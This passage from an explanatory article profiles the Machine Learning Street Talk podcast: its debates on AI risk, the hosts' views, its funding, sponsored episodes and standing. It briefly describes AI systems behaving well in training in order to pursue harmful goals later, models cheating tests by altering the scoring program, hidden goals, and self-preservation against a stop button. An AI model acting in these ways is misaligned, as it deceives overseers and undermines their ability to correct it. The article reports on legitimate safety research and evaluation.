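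They also discussed consciousness, personal identity, mathematical truth and quantum mechanics before the main block on goals and alignment, which begins after 2 hours 50 minutes. Some of these detours were relevant. For instance, whether it matters if machines replace humanity depends partly on what makes human life valuable. Others would have been hard to justify in a shorter programme. The two sides disagreed about what to call the subject. MIRI (2025), the institute Yudkowsky founded, explained in a note about the episode that he objects to the phrase "AI risk". If an asteroid were heading straight for Earth, he said, "we wouldn't call that asteroid risk".

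Two published reactions agree that the conversation improved. *Thoughts after the Wolfram and Yudkowsky discussion*, whose writer expects powerful AI to kill everyone, calls the first hour "incredibly frustrating" because Wolfram kept raising points that Yudkowsky had answered at length years before. It credits Wolfram with asking relevant questions from the second hour and with identifying a real problem, that small accidental quirks in a learning algorithm could lead to unwanted behaviour later. The blog post *Yudkowsky + Wolfram on AI Risk* (2024) calls the conversation long and rambling, and its writer hesitated to recommend it. The writer had expected the two to talk past each other, but thought they worked hard to understand one another and succeeded by the fourth hour.

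These reactions suggest that the open format made the disagreement clearer but took a lot of time, though two reactions cannot show what most viewers thought. With opening statements like those of Hotz and Leahy, listeners would have learned much sooner what each man believed, and the discussion that followed need not have been shorter.

The June 2025 conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, Gary Marcus and Dan Hendrycks was about half as long, at 2 hours 7 minutes, and its participants were less clearly opposed. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, had recently co-written a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. Marcus is a prominent critic of claims that language models are close to human intelligence, but has also campaigned for stricter regulation. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety. All three had publicly warned about dangers from AI, so Kokotajlo and Marcus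 differed largely over how soon the most powerful systems would arrive. The episode's title, *Three Red Lines We're About to Cross Toward AGI*, also presents the conversation more as a shared warning than a contest. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks.

### Separate interviews, different views

Most guests who discuss AI risk appear without an opponent. They can explain one argument more fully, but the range of views becomes clear only across several episodes. Three such episodes came out within 12 days in November 2024. On 6 November, François Chollet argued that intelligence is a tool and not dangerous in itself, and that what matters is how people use it. Yudkowsky took almost the opposite view five days later. The third guest, on 17 November, was Nora Belrose, who led research on interpreting neural networks at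 EleutherAI, the group that Leahy had founded.

Belrose criticised "counting arguments" for AI catastrophe. According to these arguments, many more harmful goals than helpful ones would make an AI behave well during training, because a system with almost any goal might behave well for a while in order to pursue that goal later. If all these goals are equally likely, a harmful one is the best guess. Belrose questioned this last step, which relies on the principle of indifference, the rule that people should give equal probability to possibilities they have no reason to distinguish.

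Training doesn't pick among possible goals at random, because networks tend to learn simple patterns before complex ones. Belrose has pointed out in written work that a similar counting argument would lead people to expect neural networks to fail on all new data, because far more of the functions that fit the training examples fail on new data than succeed. Yet networks often do well on it. This is a strong objection to treating all goals as equally likely, but it doesn't establish that training favours safe goals. That depends on which behaviour training rewards and how that behaviour carries over to new situations. Belrose accepted on the show that complex AI systems could behave in unpredictable and possibly dangerous ways.

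By 2026 the show was also interviewing people who test for such behaviour. On 4 May, Beth Barnes and David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced models, discussed models "Smart Enough to Know They're Cheating" in an episode of almost two hours. Cheating here means getting a good score in a way the testers did not intend, such as by altering the scoring program. An episode with Apollo Research on 31 July was about testing models for hidden goals. Kokotajlo returned on 8 September with Thomas Larsen to discuss their report *AI 2040: Plan A*. Less than three weeks earlier, the show had released an interview with the science writer Adam Becker titled *Every Exponential Ends — Silicon Valley Forgot*.

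### The hosts' own views

Scarfe has not always been neutral. The April 2023 episode about the open letter included objections to a pause, among them competition between countries. He stated his views most fully on 2 July, when he and David Foster, who wrote a textbook on generative AI, gave a two-hour commentary on a public debate.

The debate had taken place in Canada on 22 June. Bengio and Max Tegmark argued that AI research and development poses an existential threat, and LeCun and Melanie Mitchell argued that it does not. *Did Bengio and Tegmark lose a debate about AI x-risk* gives the opening vote as 67% to 33% in favour of Bengio and Tegmark's side. Scarfe and Foster disagreed with that side, saying that Tegmark had not explained how AI would cause extinction and that Bengio had no evidence for his claim that machines would come to want to preserve themselves. They also criticised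 LeCun, mainly for being too general. They strongly agreed with Mitchell that such scenarios were speculation, and concluded that claims of an imminent existential threat were overblown and harmful to progress.

They were right to ask for a mechanism and for probabilities rather than possibilities. But evidence about the AI of 2023 could not settle a question about much more capable systems, and the stop-button argument for self-preservation, which Leahy had made on the show in 2020, does not require a machine to have human-like desires. The later interviews with METR and Apollo are more useful here than the 2023 exchange because both organisations test how models behave.

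The written summary attributes these conclusions to both Scarfe and Foster. Duggar did not take part, so the conclusions may not reflect his views. Scarfe's later guests are poor evidence of whether he changed his mind, because he regularly interviews people he disagrees with.

"We seek diverse views on the channel", the hosts wrote with the follow-up to the Jezos debate. The guest list largely supports this, although a listener who heard only the Munk commentary could reasonably think that MLST favoured the sceptics. Besides his debates, Leahy had at least three episodes for his own views between April 2023 and March 2025, one of them with his colleague Gabriel Alfour. On the other side, Domingos had more than two hours in August 2024 to argue against any regulation of AI.

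## Audience, income and standing among machine learning podcasts

It is hard to know how many people hear these interviews. The channel had about 220,000 YouTube subscribers in October 2026, according to *Machine Learning Street Talk* (2026), a short company profile by YesPress, an outside publisher. The news site Digg showed 39,200 followers for the show on X in July 2026.

YouTube subscribers, YouTube views and podcast downloads don't measure listening. A subscriber may have stopped watching years ago. One person can add dozens of views, and the view count doesn't show how many people watched all four hours of the episode with Yudkowsky and Wolfram. A download means only that an app fetched a file, which many apps do automatically. Someone who follows a weekly show for a year might add one YouTube subscriber or about 52 podcast downloads.

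In September 2024, Machine Learning Street Talk had 1,220 subscribers and 38,550 plays on the podcast app Castbox, by the app's own count. These figures cover only one of many podcast apps, so they can't be scaled up to estimate the show's total audience.

### Where the money comes from

The hosts began raising money through the membership site Patreon in 2021. By early 2022 they also had a sponsor, Weights & Biases, which makes software for tracking machine learning experiments. That March they sought more sponsors, asking in an episode description, "Want to sponsor MLST!?" A June 2023 episode carries a message for Numerai, which runs a tournament where data scientists use its financial data to predict the stock market.

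This income did not last, and in early 2024 the hosts of Machine Learning Street Talk told listeners that they were "entirely funded from Patreon donations right now". Scarfe called the show "my main job", and another appeal said he was working on it full-time and "taking a massive financial hit". The hosts gave no amounts.

Paying members got a private Discord server, regular calls with Scarfe and Duggar, exclusive material and early access to interviews, sometimes months before release. An interview about current research can therefore be out of date by the time it becomes public.

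On another podcast, AXRP, Daniel Filan interviews AI safety researchers about their work. It rewarded its supporters differently, and none of the rewards in its *New Patreon tiers + MATS applications* (2024) required him to hold an interview back from the public. Members who paid $5 a month could see photographs of the notes he made before and during interviews. For $20 they also got on-screen thanks, and for $50 he thanked them aloud.

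MLST also has a newsletter with free and paid subscriptions. Reletter's page *Machine Learning Street Talk* lists a newsletter essay in which Scarfe and the mathematician Jeremy Budd argue that AI systems can produce novel things but that novelty alone is not creativity.

YesPress describes the show as a London media company with Scarfe as a director and sponsored production among its products. The company reportedly dates from May 2024, a few months after Scarfe went full-time, but this has not been confirmed with Companies House, the official UK register.

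Business income grew again that year. The show had a partnership with Cohere, which builds language models for companies. Tufa AI Labs, a new research laboratory in Zurich, was a sponsor by October, and CentML, which sold computing services for running AI models, was another by November. Prolific, which recruits people for studies and to supply data for AI, was a sponsor by late 2025.

These advertisers evidently expected many listeners to work in machine learning. Weights & Biases and CentML sold tools to people who build AI systems, Numerai wanted data scientists, and Tufa used its messages to recruit researchers. This is better evidence about the audience than the modelled ages and incomes that podcast directories sell, though it reflects what advertisers believed rather than a survey of listeners.

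### Sponsored episodes

In 2025 companies paid for whole episodes as well as advertisements. Six of that year's 53 episodes in the Machine Learning Street Talk feed have "sponsored" in their titles.

| Date in 2025 | Subject | Length |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | CentML, with its head of global sales | 54 minutes |
| 12 March | The Tau programming language | 101 minutes |
| 26 May | Chai, a platform for social chatbots | 50 minutes |
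| 18 October | Prolific, with two of its vice presidents | 79 minutes |
| 3 November | Why AI still depends on people | 24 minutes |
| 20 December | AI benchmarks, with two guests from Prolific | 16 minutes |

Because the label is in the title, listeners know about the payment before they press play. The payment doesn't make the guests wrong. The December episode is about whether benchmarks tell the full story, and there are good reasons to think they don't. But Prolific sells access to human evaluators, so it would gain if listeners decided that automated tests were not enough.

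Episodes without the label are harder to judge. A Cohere co-founder appeared in October 2024. CentML's chief executive was the guest on 13 November, and CentML was advertising on the show four days later. Neither episode's title mentions sponsorship, but the hosts may have disclosed any payment in the description or the recording.

In a two-star review from spring 2026, reproduced by the directory Rephonic, a listener in Germany complained that at their worst, entire episodes of Machine Learning Street Talk "felt like thinly veiled sponsored ads for overhyped startups". Companies had paid for six entire episodes in 2025, but the sponsorship was disclosed. The complaint would be more serious if it applied to the other 47 episodes from that year, but one review is little evidence that it does.

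### Weights & Biases, Tufa and the question of bias

The show had faced a similar problem in June 2022, when Scarfe and Duggar interviewed Lukas Biewald, the head of Weights & Biases. They wrote in the episode's description in the show's feed that "we didn't get paid by Weights and Biases to conduct this interview", but the company was already a sponsor, so the hosts had a reason to stay on good terms with him.

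Chapters about the company, its plans and its competitors take up about 14 minutes. Nearly three of those minutes are about its sponsorship of machine learning channels on YouTube, so the hosts did discuss the relationship in front of listeners. A friendly tone would be weak evidence of whether sponsorship influenced the hosts, because a week later they talked to an engineer at Cerebras, a chip company not known to have sponsored the show, and called one chapter "Cerebras is a cool place to work".

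Tufa's sponsorship raises a harder question because of ARC, a reasoning benchmark created by François Chollet. In the original version, each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured squares before and after a change. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. People usually find this easy, but AI systems did badly at it for years.

Tufa had a direct interest in ARC. In a message in the Machine Learning Street Talk feed on 22 October 2024, it invited listeners to work on the benchmark with the team MindsAI, which it called the "current ARC winners". MindsAI was only leading the 2024 contest, which was still open. By 17 November Tufa had bought the team. MindsAI finished with the highest score but did not meet the requirement to publish its code, so the first prize went to another team.

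Meanwhile, the show covered ARC often. Six of the 100 episodes between October 2024 and early November 2026 have ARC in their titles, and Chollet was a guest on four, all within six months. A listener could reasonably wonder whether Tufa's money influenced this coverage.

Most of it has better explanations. In June 2020, more than four years before Tufa sponsored them, the hosts had discussed the paper in which Chollet proposed ARC. The 2024 contest and the launch of a second version in March 2025 were also news for anyone interested in machine reasoning. In February 2025 the show also interviewed two of Tufa's rivals, Daniel Franzen and Jan Disselhoff, whose team had won the first prize.

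The interview of 22 March 2025 deserves more scrutiny because the guest, Mohamed Osman, was a sponsor's researcher promoting the kind of method the sponsor was working on. Osman, a member of MindsAI, discussed test-time adaptation, in which a model keeps adjusting itself while it works on a new problem. MindsAI had relied on this approach, and the episode's title calls it "the key to reasoning with DL" (deep learning).

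That is a conflict of interest, and listeners who had heard the sponsor messages could recognise it. To show bias, a critic would need to compare the interview with those of rival teams and find, for example, that Scarfe had challenged their claims but not similar ones from Osman. The choice of guest does not show bias by itself, since a team with the highest score would be an obvious guest for any show that covered the contest.

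### Compared with other podcasts

MLST competes for time with several other long interview shows.

| Podcast | Format | Technical level | Typical guests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLST | Long interviews, mostly with one guest | High, with much philosophy | AI researchers, neuroscientists, philosophers |
| TWIML | Interviews by Sam Charrington | Fairly high, often practical | Researchers and engineers |
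| Latent Space | Interviews and discussions | High, about building with AI | Engineers and company founders |
| Dwarkesh Podcast | Long, closely prepared interviews | Varies with the guest | AI researchers, executives, historians |
| Lex Fridman Podcast | Very long conversations | Mostly general | Scientists, entrepreneurs, politicians |
| AXRP | Interviews about a guest's research | Very high | AI safety researchers |

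TWIML, originally called This Week in Machine Learning & AI, is the closest to MLST in subject. Charrington started it in mid-2016, almost four years before MLST, and it has released more than 740 episodes. Recent ones cover practical matters such as running AI models on Apple's chips. Someone who wants to use new methods at work would probably learn more from TWIML or Latent Space than from MLST, and someone who wants the details of a safety paper would do better with AXRP. Of the six, MLST is the most likely to cover both technical subjects, such as speech recognition, and philosophical ones, such as whether a machine can have a mind.

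Audience comparisons are much weaker. TWIML reported more than seven million downloads after about three years, but downloads are not comparable to YouTube subscribers. Fridman's channel has millions of subscribers, many times more than MLST's. Rephonic lists Latent Space and the Dwarkesh Podcast first among shows with audiences similar to MLST's, which suggests that many people listen to more than one of these shows.

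### Access to laboratories

The best evidence of the show's standing is the access Google DeepMind gave it in 2025. On 14 May the company announced AlphaEvolve, a system in which language models write and improve algorithms. On 5 August it announced Genie 3, which generates virtual worlds users can move through. The show released an interview about each the day it was announced, and called the first "exclusive" and the second a "World Exclusive".

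The interview came out that day, so the company almost certainly told Scarfe the news beforehand and trusted him to keep it quiet. It could have chosen from many larger outlets, so it presumably valued an audience that could follow a technical explanation.

The advantage of such access was mainly timing, since TWIML also has an episode on Genie 3. A host who embarrasses a laboratory on launch day may not be invited back, and this pressure exists even without payment. Launch-day interviewers also have little chance to consult outside researchers who have tried the system.

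In June 2026 the show interviewed John Jumper, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for his work on AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. The title, *He won a Nobel here for AlphaFold. Then he left.*, refers to his departure from his employer, so the interview is better evidence of the show's appeal to a famous scientist than of its relations with that employer.

Researchers' institutions have also publicised appearances. Five days after the April 2022 episode with Yasaman Razeghi and Sameer Singh, their university, UC Irvine, published a news item titled *Machine Learning ‘Street Talk’ Podcast Features Reality Check from Sameer Singh* (2022). A year later, Vaidyanathan (2023) announced on a University of Waterloo research group's website, in *Machine Learning Street Talk appearance*, that a colleague had been on the show. Both institutions were promoting their own people,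 so the notices show only that they thought an appearance worth mentioning. Repeat visits by Chollet, Friston and LeCun, who had no shortage of other invitations, are stronger evidence of the show's standing. Newspapers and magazines have written little about it.

### Why directory rankings show little

In June 2026, Rephonic ranked Machine Learning Street Talk 44th among technology podcasts on Spotify in the UK. On Apple Podcasts, it ranked 89th in the UK, 121st in the United States and 227th in Canada. These charts respond strongly to recent activity, so a show can climb quickly without a large audience. They also mix AI podcasts with other technology shows and leave out people who watch on YouTube.

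The show's average rating of 4.8 out of 5 comes from 706 voluntary ratings. Rephonic's information was also out of date, as the newest episode it listed was from January and the show had released several since.

A different podcast, also named Machine Learning Street Talk, has been running since 2024. Its Play Podcasts page lists 726 episodes, released almost daily, most of them between 8 and 13 minutes long. Anyone who searches a podcast directory by name alone could easily get the ranking or episode count of the wrong show.
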